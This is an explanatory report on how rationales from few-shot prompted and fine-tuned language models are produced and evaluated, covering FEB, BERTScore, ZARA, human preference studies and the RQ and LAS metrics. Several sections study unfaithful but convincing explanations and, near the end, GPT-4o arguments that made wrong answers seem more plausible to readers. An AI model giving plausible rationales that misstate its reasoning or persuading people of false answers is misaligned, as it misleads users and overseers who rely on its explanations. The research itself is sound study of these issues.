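# Rationales from few-shot prompting and from fine-tuned models: how their quality is measured and compared

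## What is a rationale, and how do prompting and fine-tuning each produce one?

A rationale, also called an explanation, is free text that a person or a language model writes to explain an answer. Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Since the late 2010s, researchers have used two main methods to get rationales from these models. In fine-tuning, they train the model on many human-written explanations for one task, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. In few-shot prompting, they leave the weights unchanged and put a few worked examples in the text that the model continues. Few-shot prompting also led to chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so comparing the two methods is relevant to how far people can rely on that reasoning.

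Some rationales give almost no information. One question in a test of everyday knowledge is what happens when someone does not pay attention while bathing. The choices include dry skin, reading a newspaper and the correct answer, "slip and fall". A vacuous rationale merely joins question and answer: people who do not pay attention when bathing slip and fall. A useful one supplies a reason. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) prints a human annotator's rationale beside one from a fine-tuned model. The annotator wrote that people bathe in bathrooms, that water can make bathrooms slippery, and that "slipperiness can cause one to slip and fall". The model wrote "Bathing can cause slip and fall when one is not paying attention" and then repeated the point in other words. Its rationale is true and supports the right choice, but it leaves out that water can make bathrooms slippery.

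### The human explanations

Both methods need examples of people explaining answers, and four datasets recur in the experiments.

- e-SNLI covers natural language inference: given a premise and a hypothesis, decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected human explanations for an existing set of 570,000 such pairs, and had workers redo the 11% that followed an empty template such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]".
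- CoS-E explains the answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself!*, showed workers the correct choice and asked why it was the most appropriate; the second version has 9,741 training questions. Many of its explanations are poor.
- ECQA, which Aggarwal and colleagues released in 2021, explains CommonsenseQA answers afresh and more carefully, and also says why the other choices are wrong.
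- StrategyQA holds 2,780 yes/no questions whose reasoning steps the wording does not reveal, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, attached to each a breakdown into steps and the Wikipedia paragraphs that settle them.

The quality of this material matters because models copy it. One CoS-E annotator, explaining why a girl thought boys had "cooties", wrote the irrelevant phrase "american horror comedy film directed".

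### Fine-tuning

Most of the fine-tuned models in this literature are versions of T5, a model from Google that treats every task as turning one text into another. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, gave a simple recipe for making it explain itself. They put the word "explain" in front of the input. As the target output they wrote the correct label, then "explanation:", then the human's explanation. For a film review that complained about the acting, the target read "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each target token, given the input x and the target tokens before it:

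log p(y₁, …, y_U | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

At test time, the model receives only the word "explain" and a new input, and it generates a label and an explanation one token at a time. Researchers can include examples without explanations in the same training run by leaving that word out, so a large labeled dataset can make up for having few explanations.

An explanation is usually much longer than a label, so it contributes most of the terms in the sum. Camburu and colleagues had this problem with an earlier kind of network and weighted the two parts separately, with a total loss of α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation; α = 0.6 gave their answer-first model the best accuracy. With or without this weighting, training rewards a rationale for resembling what a person wrote, but does not compare it with the computation that led to the label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in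 *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, warn that a large enough model could learn to label well and to imitate human explanations well without using any shared information for the two.

### Few-shot prompting

Prompting can produce a rationale without fine-tuning the model. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) uses GPT-3, OpenAI's model with about 175 billion parameters (weights). The prompt for natural language inference opens with the line "Let's explain classification decisions." It then gives 8 to 24 solved examples, each with a premise, a hypothesis, the correct label, the word "why?" and an explanation. The final case stops after "why?", and GPT-3 writes the explanation. Given the premise that a dog is carrying an object in the snow, the hypothesis that the dog is asleep in its dog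 house, and the label "false", GPT-3 wrote that a dog cannot carry something while asleep.

The examples in a few-shot prompt set the style of the rationale as well as the task. When the prompt contained CoS-E explanations, GPT-3 reproduced one of that dataset's stock phrases, "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling of "through".

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) moved the explanation before the answer to raise accuracy. Prompted with eight worked examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 with an added answer-checker on a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

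One method falls between prompting and fine-tuning. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) formatted 48 examples as prompts and then trained T5 models on them. The method is called "few-shot" because it uses few examples, but this report counts it as fine-tuning because it changes the model's weights.

### The order of answer and rationale

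Either method can produce the rationale before or after the answer. X denotes the input, Y the model's answer, Y* the correct answer and R the rationale.

| Order | What the model does | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| X→RY, explain-then-predict | Writes the rationale, then the answer | p(r given x) · p(y given x, r) |
| X→YR, predict-then-explain | Writes the answer, then the rationale | p(y given x) · p(r given x, y) |
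| XY*→R, explaining a given answer | Receives the correct answer and writes only the rationale | p(r given x, y*) |

The text of a rationale can influence the answer only in X→RY, where the model writes the rationale before the answer. In X→YR, the model writes the answer first, but the sample rationales in the prompt can still affect it, as Ye and Durrett (2022) point out in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*.

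Their results show both effects. On e-SNLI, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 with extra training on instructions) answered 56.8% of cases correctly with no explanations in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 41.8% when the rationale came before the answer and rose to 59.4% when it came after, even though the model then wrote its rationale too late to affect the answer. So a rationale that can influence the answer may well make it worse. With a later model, text-davinci-002, writing the rationale first improved accuracy on all three of their tasks.

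The order of the label and the explanation may also affect the rationale. In Camburu and colleagues' experiments, among cases with a correct label, 35% of explanations were correct when the label came first, against 50% and 64% for two models that explained first. The explain-first models' label accuracy was a little over two points lower. Other differences may have contributed to these results, since the team selected the answer-first model for its labels and the other two for their explanations, and only the 64% model had an attention mechanism. The explain-first design was also unusually strict, because a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. It can choose the wrong label even when the explanation is sound, because the same explanation can support different labels. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a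 person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park".

The model makes no decision in XY*→R, so its rationale can explain why an answer is right but not why the model chose it. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 could competitively explain correct labels even for cases it had got wrong.

### Qualities of a rationale that can come apart

Plausibility is how well a rationale justifies the answer to a human reader. Marasović and colleagues measured it by asking three annotators whether the explanation justified the answer, and scored "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no" as 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Informativeness is how much relevant content a rationale adds beyond a vacuous one. Chen and colleagues designed the REV score to measure it.

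Ye and Durrett call a rationale factual if it agrees with the text the model was given, and consistent if the model's answer follows from it. In one of their examples, InstructGPT correctly reported from the text that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then named Atzerodt as the older man, so the rationale was factual but inconsistent. For StrategyQA, where the model gets a question without a passage, the nearest equivalent to factuality is whether the rationale is true of the world.

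A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human raters cannot judge this, since anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. A rater's approval measures plausibility instead. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real grounds. In such a case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise defines plausibility so that a rationale can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

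A rationale can be informative and convincing but false, as one StrategyQA item shows. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, showed them a model's rationale, and asked again. The rationale put the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s and Capone's birth in 1888. Both dates are wrong, since the movement flourished in the 1920s and Capone was born in 1899. Yet the majority answer went from wrong to right. The rationale was informative because it supplied dates relevant to the question, and it was convincing enough to change people's minds. Readers can't tell from the text whether it was also faithful. The models in this study wrote the answer before the rationale, so the written dates did not produce the answer, though the model could in principle have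 used the same false dates internally.

In practice, plausibility and faithfulness may still tend to rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation across models between plausibility, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a measure of faithfulness. Models with instruction training scored high on both. The paper cautions that its sample of models was small, and a correlation across models gives little assurance that any single plausible rationale is faithful.

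### What else differs between the two routes

Hardly any experiment comparing prompting with fine-tuning changes only the method. The three below are among the main sources of evidence on how people judge the two kinds of rationale, and each varies several things.

| Study | Fine-tuned side | Prompted side | Correct answer supplied? | Items judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marasović and colleagues | T5 models up to 2.8 billion parameters, 48 examples | GPT-3, 28 to 45 examples | No | Only those the model answered correctly |
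| Joshi and colleagues | T5-Large on the full training set; T5-3B on 128 examples | GPT-3, 6 examples | No | Correct and incorrect |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | None; human explanations from the datasets stand in | GPT-3, 8 to 24 examples | Yes | A random 250 per dataset |

Model size is the most obvious confound, since GPT-3 is more than sixty times as large as the biggest T5 model in these comparisons. Among Marasović and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the largest scored an average of 14.8 points out of 100 higher on plausibility than the smallest. That is about twice the gap between the largest and GPT-3, so size alone could account for GPT-3's lead.

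By contrast, using only 48 examples favors prompting, because fine-tuning's main advantage is that it can use thousands. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained T5-Large on 7,598 ECQA questions. Marasović and colleagues also put more effort into T5's prompts, searching extensively for the best format. They did no such search for GPT-3 because evaluating a single prompt cost $1,050.

Giving a model the correct answer considerably improves its rationales. In a study by Chen and colleagues of T5-Large on 230 ECQA questions, people rated rationales written with the correct answer above those from versions that had to find the answer themselves. A prompted model that receives the answer therefore has an advantage over a fine-tuned model that does not.

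Wiegreffe and colleagues supplied the correct answer because, in pilot studies, they found it hard to avoid bias against an explanation when they disagreed with its answer. The usual alternative is to judge only the items that each model answered correctly. They warn that this may overestimate quality, since the items a model gets wrong may also be the ones it explains badly. With this method, raters also see a somewhat different set of questions for each model.

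Papers use "GPT-3" to refer to different models. Wiegreffe and colleagues prompted the original model. Both Marasović and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues prompted an early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned using instructions and human annotations, though not on the task at hand.

That mixture is now normal. Developers train general-purpose models on instructions and then by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, such as a chain of thought that ends in the right answer. Users then prompt these models, often without worked examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a simple instruction like "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought. A current model's explanation therefore depends on both its training across many tasks, which shapes how it explains, and the prompt, which determines what it explains. The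 older experiments instead compare a small model trained on human rationales for one task with a large general-purpose model given a handful of them in its prompt.

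## Which rationales do people find more convincing?

In experiments from 2021 and 2022, people found GPT-3's prompted rationales somewhat more convincing than those of small fine-tuned models, and human explanations more convincing still. When GPT-3's prompt contained better examples, people found its explanations more convincing than the human ones in one dataset and about as convincing in another. These ratings are a limited measure of quality because raters gave little credit for new information and accepted GPT-3's explanations about as readily whether or not the model would have answered the question correctly on its own.

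### The FEB benchmark

The most direct comparison comes from Marasović and colleagues, who built the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB) to test how well models explain their answers after seeing only a few examples. Two of its four tasks use e-SNLI and ECQA, though the team kept only the part of each ECQA explanation that supports the correct answer. In the third task, ComVE, the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences. In the fourth, SBIC, it decides whether a post is offensive, and the explanations follow fixed patterns, such as "This post does not imply anything offensive."

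For each task, the team drew 60 random sets of 48 training examples and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. The figures below are for the largest models, which were T5 for e-SNLI and UnifiedQA for the other tasks. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 with extra training in question answering. GPT-3 received as many of the 48 examples as its prompt could hold. The fine-tuned models answered 350 test questions per set, but GPT-3 answered only 18 because of the cost.

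Crowdworkers then rated the plausibility of both the human explanation and the model's for six correctly answered questions from each set, or 360 per model and task. On every task except ECQA, they had to answer the question correctly themselves before rating the explanations. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, GPT-3 | BERTScore, fine-tuned | BERTScore, GPT-3 | Plausibility, fine-tuned | Plausibility, GPT-3 | Plausibility, human |
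|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4 | 65.4 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 65.9 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 89.0 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 67.6 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 71.7 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 78.5 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 63.3 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

People rated GPT-3's rationales about seven points more plausible on average than the fine-tuned model's, and rated human explanations almost 26 points higher than GPT-3's. GPT-3 led the fine-tuned model by 8.5 to 10.9 points on ECQA, ComVE and SBIC, which is more than three standard errors on each dataset. The two models were nearly tied on e-SNLI.

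Although the two models tied overall, their scores varied widely by label. When the hypothesis was neutral (neither entailed nor contradicted by the premise), GPT-3 scored 66.0 and T5 46.8. On contradictions, T5 scored 50.9 and GPT-3 43.8. Both scored only 27.1 on entailment, where people also did worst, with 63.5. Entailment is hard to explain because the hypothesis often just restates part of the premise.

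SBIC's average is misleading too. For a harmless post, a model only has to repeat the fixed sentence, and both models scored above 92. On offensive posts, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and the fine-tuned model 33.8, so GPT-3's lead there was more than twice its overall lead on the task.

GPT-3 had its largest overall lead on ECQA, but raters also agreed least about its rationales there. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. On ECQA, kappa was 0.35 for the fine-tuned model's rationales and 0.12 for GPT-3's. An average over 360 items can still be fairly stable, but the raters hardly agreed on which of GPT-3's rationales were convincing. ECQA was also the task on which raters did not have to answer the question first, because the team could not teach them to choose reliably among several likely answers.

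The small training sets may have held the fine-tuned models back less than expected. Narang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on all the CoS-E labels but only 100 of the explanations, and on inspection its explanations were about as good as those of a model trained on all the explanations. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5-Large and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo on e-SNLI and a fact-checking dataset, then tested them on 19 other datasets. On those 19, models trained on at most 128 examples per label did about as well as models trained on the full training data. But results on unfamiliar data may understate the benefit of more training examples on the original task.

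### Why BERTScore favors the fine-tuned model

BERTScore, FEB's automatic measure of explanation quality, gives the opposite result from the human ratings. The fine-tuned model scores higher on three of the four tasks, with a 19-point lead on e-SNLI.

BERTScore compares a model's rationale with the human one. A language model turns every token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The method pairs each token in the model's rationale with the most similar token in the human explanation and averages these similarities to get a precision, P. It does the same in the other direction to get a recall, R, and combines the two:

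F = 2PR / (P + R)

FEB then gives a score of zero to every rationale that comes with a wrong answer. Over N questions, the reported number is therefore:

FEB score = (1/N) · Σ Fᵢ over the correctly answered questions = accuracy × average F on those questions

A model that answers more questions correctly gets a higher explanation score even if its explanations are no better. Dividing the score by accuracy removes this effect. On ECQA, the fine-tuned model's 59.0 divided by 65.9 gives 0.895, and GPT-3's 54.4 divided by 60.6 gives 0.898. On the other three tasks, the two ratios also differ by less than 0.01, and GPT-3's is slightly higher every time. The fine-tuned model's higher explanation scores therefore come entirely from its higher accuracy. On e-SNLI, T5 had an advantage in answering because its original training already included natural language inference.

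Even after this correction, BERTScore misses differences that people notice. The smallest T5, with about 200 million parameters, has a ratio of 0.900 on e-SNLI and the largest has 0.905, but their plausibility scores are 16.7 and 41.6.

Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) introduced the zero rule in *e-ViL*, a benchmark of explanations for questions about images. They assumed for simplicity that a rationale for a wrong answer is itself wrong, and they wanted to stop models from scoring well with a few good explanations while neglecting the task. The rule makes sense for an overall score, but that score does not measure explanation quality alone. Kayser and colleagues also compared ten automatic metrics with human ratings of 3,566 explanations. BERTScore had the highest correlation, at only 0.293.

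The human ratings have the opposite bias because they cover only correct answers, which leaves out the many questions GPT-3 got wrong. Multiplying plausibility by accuracy applies the zero rule to them too, giving averages of 35.1 for GPT-3 and 33.7 for the fine-tuned model. This calculation is rough because the team balanced the rated items by label, but it suggests that the two models were about equally likely to give a correct answer with a convincing reason.

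### A later gain for small fine-tuned models

In 2023, a method called ZARA raised the FEB scores of the fine-tuned models without using a larger model or more human explanations. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, let a model create extra training examples for itself:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the usual 48 examples.
2. The model wrote answers and rationales for new, unlabeled questions.
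3. Three existing models for natural language inference estimated whether each rationale supported its answer. In ComVE, for example, the rationale "you can't drive a computer" should contradict the sentence "i drove my computer to the gas station".
4. The team kept the pairs with a high average score, added them to the 48 examples and fine-tuned the original model again.

The table shows the results for the largest model, before and after ZARA. The last column divides BERTScore by accuracy, as above.

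| Task | Accuracy | BERTScore | BERTScore ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4 → 89.5 | 79.1 → 81.3 | 0.905 → 0.908 |
| ECQA | 65.9 → 70.0 | 59.0 → 62.2 | 0.895 → 0.889 |
| ComVE | 89.0 → 93.7 | 81.0 → 85.9 | 0.910 → 0.917 |
| SBIC | 71.7 → 76.1 | 68.9 → 73.3 | 0.961 → 0.963 |

ZARA's explanation scores have the same flaw as FEB's. BERTScore rose by 2.2 to 4.9 points, but the ratio hardly changed, and it fell on ECQA, so almost all of the gain in the explanation score comes from more correct answers. The study's human ratings cover rationales from the model's first round of training, so they cannot show whether people would find the final model's rationales more convincing.

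Those ratings included rationales for wrong answers, and on all four tasks plausible rationales came with correct answers much more often than implausible ones did. This supports the warning by Wiegreffe and colleagues about rating only rationales for correct answers, as FEB does. In one exception, a model chose "couch" instead of "bed" as the place where a man who missed his flight had stayed, and gave a plausible rationale for it.

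### GPT-3 against crowdworkers

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared explanations people wrote with explanations GPT-3 wrote when given the correct answers. For each question, three crowdworkers saw GPT-3's explanation beside the human-written one from the dataset and chose the one that better explained the answer, or called a tie.

The researchers ran the comparison in three versions. In the first, GPT-3's prompt used crowdworkers' explanations from the same dataset as examples. In the second, the prompt's examples came from 115 explanations that the researchers wrote carefully themselves. In the third, they kept their own examples, but had GPT-3 write five explanations per question and used a trained filter to pick one.

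| Dataset | GPT-3 version | Preferred human (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers' examples | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| CoS-E | Researchers' examples | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| CoS-E | Researchers' examples and filter | 2.9 | 3.6 | 93.5 |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers' examples | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
| ECQA | Researchers' examples | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| ECQA | Researchers' examples and filter | 19.9 | 10.0 | 70.1 |
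| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers' examples | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' examples | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' examples and filter | 49.9 | 6.9 | 43.2 |

The quality of the examples made a large difference. When crowdworkers compared GPT-3's explanations directly, they preferred those based on the researchers' examples by 79.6% to 6.9% on CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% on ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% on e-SNLI. This gives prompting a practical advantage, because a small team can write 115 good explanations, while rewriting the thousands in a typical fine-tuning dataset would take far more work.

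The filter addresses a different weakness, which is that GPT-3 often produced a good explanation among several attempts but could not reliably identify it. GPT-3 generated five explanations per question, one by choosing the most probable token at each step and four by random sampling. For 82.0% of CommonsenseQA questions and 52.4% of inference items, at least one of the five was acceptable to all three raters. The explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability was acceptable to all three in only 52.0% and 32.0% of cases, respectively.

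To select better explanations, the team fine-tuned T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter relative of T5, to predict whether people would accept an explanation, using crowdworkers' judgments of about 4,500 GPT-3 explanations per task. Raters unanimously accepted its picks in 59.9% and 38.7% of cases. The best system in this study therefore used a prompted model to write the explanations and a fine-tuned model to select them. The filter barely helped on e-SNLI, where raters still preferred the human explanations.

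### Are human explanations a ceiling for fine-tuned models?

These results apply to fine-tuned models only if, as Wiegreffe and colleagues assumed, the human explanations are a reasonable upper bound on the quality of what a model trained to imitate them could produce. In that case, if GPT-3 matches the human explanations, it should at least match a model trained on them.

Narang and colleagues had already found two exceptions. For each of four datasets, they took 100 explanations from a fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters and 100 from the dataset itself. Five crowdworkers judged by majority vote whether each explanation supported its label.

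| Dataset | Fine-tuned T5 accepted (%) | Human explanations accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90 | 78 |
| CoS-E | 30 | 16 |
| Movie Reviews | 94 | 99 |
| MultiRC | 50 | 51 |

On e-SNLI and CoS-E, the two datasets with free-text explanations, people found the fine-tuned model's explanations more convincing than the human-written ones it was trained on. The model's explanations were no more convincing than people's on Movie Reviews and MultiRC (a reading test), where explanations are passages copied from the text. With 100 items per dataset, the differences on e-SNLI and CoS-E are a little over two standard errors, so the evidence is moderate.

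A likely reason is that individual annotators make unpredictable mistakes. A model trained on thousands of explanations learns what they have in common, and its most probable output leaves out one person's stray phrase, so its explanations can be more consistent than the annotators' own.

Other fine-tuned models have stayed well below their human examples. In FEB, T5 scored 41.6 on e-SNLI against 77.4 for human explanations, but it was trained on only 48 examples and had a quarter of the parameters. In the *e-ViL* benchmark, Kayser and colleagues trained models on full datasets, and the best averaged 68.5 against 79.3 for human explanations. The human level is a reasonable guess at the upper limit for many fine-tuned models, but a large one can exceed it.

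On CoS-E, raters would probably also prefer GPT-3's explanations to a fine-tuned model's, since raters preferred them to the human explanations by a wide margin and accepted only 30% of T5's. On e-SNLI, raters preferred the human explanations to GPT-3's, so they might have preferred the large T5's by an even wider margin. Narang and colleagues have no result for ECQA, where GPT-3's explanations tied with the human ones, because the dataset did not exist yet.

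### What raters reward

To understand these preferences, Wiegreffe and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each explanation separately on seven attributes. The crowdworkers first saw the explanation alone and judged its grammar, its truth, and whether they could assess its truth without more context. They then saw the question and the correct answer, and judged the other attributes. The table gives average scores for unfiltered explanations from GPT-3, prompted with the researchers' examples. On the yes/no questions, 1 means everyone answered "yes" and −1 means everyone answered "no".

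| Attribute | GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3 on inference | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Can be judged without context | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Factual | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Adds new information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Supports the answer | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Amount of information (0 is ideal) | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
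| Acceptable overall | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-3's explanations were almost always grammatical and usually true, but they added little. The ECQA explanations added far more and supported the answer better, yet raters found them less acceptable. Part of the reason may be that ECQA explanations also rule out the other answer choices, which seemed superfluous because raters could not see those choices. Poor grammar may also have contributed. In the head-to-head test, where raters were told to ignore minor mistakes, ECQA and GPT-3 tied.

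The researchers then calculated how closely acceptability tracked each of the other attributes, using Spearman's correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same items. Grammar had the highest correlation (0.31), followed by being able to judge the statement without context (0.25), support for the answer (0.22), factuality (0.17) and amount of information (0.16). The correlation with new information was only 0.05, so a rationale's acceptability is almost unrelated to whether it adds anything to the question, which is the quality that REV measures.

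People do seem to favor explanations that add new information when they choose among several by the same writer. The 0.05 doesn't rule this out, because it pools explanations from all five sources, including ECQA's informative but often ungrammatical ones. The filter compares several GPT-3 explanations of the same question. It was trained only on judgments of acceptability, but on the 156 CommonsenseQA questions where it chose something other than GPT-3's default explanation, the score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7. Support for the answer rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8.

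### Explaining answers that GPT-3 would have got wrong

Wiegreffe and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 explains an answer better when it can find that answer itself. They removed the explanations from the prompt and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. It got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on natural language inference. They then compared the ratings of its explanations for the questions it answered correctly and the ones it answered incorrectly. All of these explanations were written for the correct answer.

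Raters found GPT-3's explanations about equally acceptable whether its answers were right or wrong. Average acceptability on CommonsenseQA was 0.5 in both cases, even though the explanations for wrong answers scored lower on support for the answer (0.3 versus 0.7) and factuality (0.7 versus 0.9). On inference, acceptability averaged −0.1 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones. The researchers concluded that such explanations were not faithful enough for use in real applications.

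This result is compatible with the ZARA study, in which Chen, Yen and colleagues found that plausible rationales tend to accompany correct answers. The small models in that study explained their own answers, so after a mistake they had to argue for something false, and they usually did it badly. GPT-3 was always given a true answer to explain. Plausibility can therefore help detect a weak model's mistakes when the model explains its own answer, but it is poor evidence that a model given the answer could have found it alone.

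### Ratings from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of more capable models rarely compare prompting with fine-tuning on human rationales. Human rating has also become a smaller part of the research. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers often have people rate only a small subset of explanations as a quality check, because of the cost.

One such check compares the same models before and after fine-tuning, which removes the difference in size. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 that were trained further to make their explanations match the parts of the input that influenced their decisions. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations on ECQA and a school science test. Plausibility averaged 2.92 out of 3 before the extra training and 2.88 after. The sample is small, and the models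 were not trained to imitate human explanations. Both averages were also so close to the maximum that these ratings could hardly have shown an improvement.

Some automatic scores improve on BERTScore by not needing a human explanation for comparison. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes using a single human explanation as the standard, because an ambiguous question can have several valid explanations. In their study of fine-tuned models, Yang and colleagues had people rate explanations from 13 models and compared four metrics that need no such reference. A score from an 11-billion-parameter T5 agreed best with people's ratings. It predicts whether readers would accept an explanation, as the filter for GPT-3 does.

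A model's reasoning before an answer can be much less convincing than an explanation written afterwards. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested this with DeepSeek R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. They used questions about which events overlapped in time. Each of 100 participants saw five questions with one of four kinds of text:

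| Text shown | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| R1's original reasoning | 3.46 |
| An explanation of it by GPT-4o-mini, written after the answer | 4.28 |
| A summary of it by GPT-4o-mini | 4.54 |
| A correct chain of steps generated by an algorithm | 4.84 |

The researchers also fine-tuned four smaller models on each kind of text. Training on R1's original reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, although participants had rated that reasoning lowest on every measure of clarity. Participants rated the training texts, not the fine-tuned models' explanations, so the study does not show how convincing people would find those explanations.

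Capable models can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for and against answers to 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and a test of social situations. They chose GPT-4o in a pilot study with four models, whose rationales raters found hard to tell apart in quality. In the main study, people read an argument and then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). The table shows how their average ratings differed from those of people who read no argument.

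| Argument shown | Correct answers, social test | Correct answers, CommonsenseQA | Wrong answers, social test | Wrong answers, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o's arguments changed people's ratings of answers even on everyday questions that they could check against their own experience. Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point. Arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings, perhaps because defending something obvious makes readers question whether it is obvious. Part of this could be a statistical drift toward the middle of the scale, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. But drift cannot explain why arguments against wrong answers lowered their already low ratings further.

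## How can a metric tell whether a rationale adds anything?

Most metrics for this purpose have a second model, the evaluator, predict the answer with and without the rationale, and score the rationale by the difference. The earliest such metrics, RQ and LAS, also give high scores to rationales that merely repeat the answer. REV compares each rationale with a vacuous one, which corrects this problem on some datasets but not on others. Its scores mean little outside the dataset and evaluator used to compute them.

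### RQ and LAS

Both metrics build on simulatability, how much a rationale helps an observer predict a model's output. If observers predict 60% of the outputs from the inputs alone and 75% with the rationales added, the gain is 15 points. The observers were originally people, but in 2020 two teams replaced them with trained models.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe and colleagues defined Rationale Quality (RQ) by how often the evaluator finds the correct answer y*:

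RQ = accuracy on y* given x and r − accuracy on y* given x

The researchers trained one T5-Base model on inputs with human rationales and another on inputs alone. They used the correct answer as the target because the corrupted inputs they also fed to models often made the outputs too garbled to predict. One author scored 60 items by hand and agreed with the metric in 82.5% of cases.

Human explanations raised the evaluator's accuracy by 7.8 points on e-SNLI and by 19.1 on the second version of CoS-E. Rationales from a fine-tuned T5-Base lowered it by 0.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. A likely reason is that when the model's answer is wrong, its rationale supports that answer and leads the evaluator away from the correct one. RQ therefore partly measures the explained model's accuracy.

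Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the model's own answer ŷ as the target. They also tried to control for leakage, which occurs when a rationale gives the answer away. Leakage is not a defect in itself. Their evaluator could work out the answer from the human explanation alone about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. They calculated Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS) in four steps:

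1. Train a T5-Base evaluator to predict ŷ, randomly hiding the input or the rationale during training so that it learns to use both.
2. Put a rationale in the leaking group if the evaluator can predict ŷ from the rationale alone, and in the non-leaking group if it cannot.
3. In each group, subtract the evaluator's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with the input and the rationale. This gives LAS₁ for the leaking group and LAS₀ for the other.
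4. Average the two: LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

LAS gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their size. Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy in their group by 10 points, while the other 10 lower accuracy in theirs by 20 points. The average gain over all 100 is 7 points, but LAS is −5.

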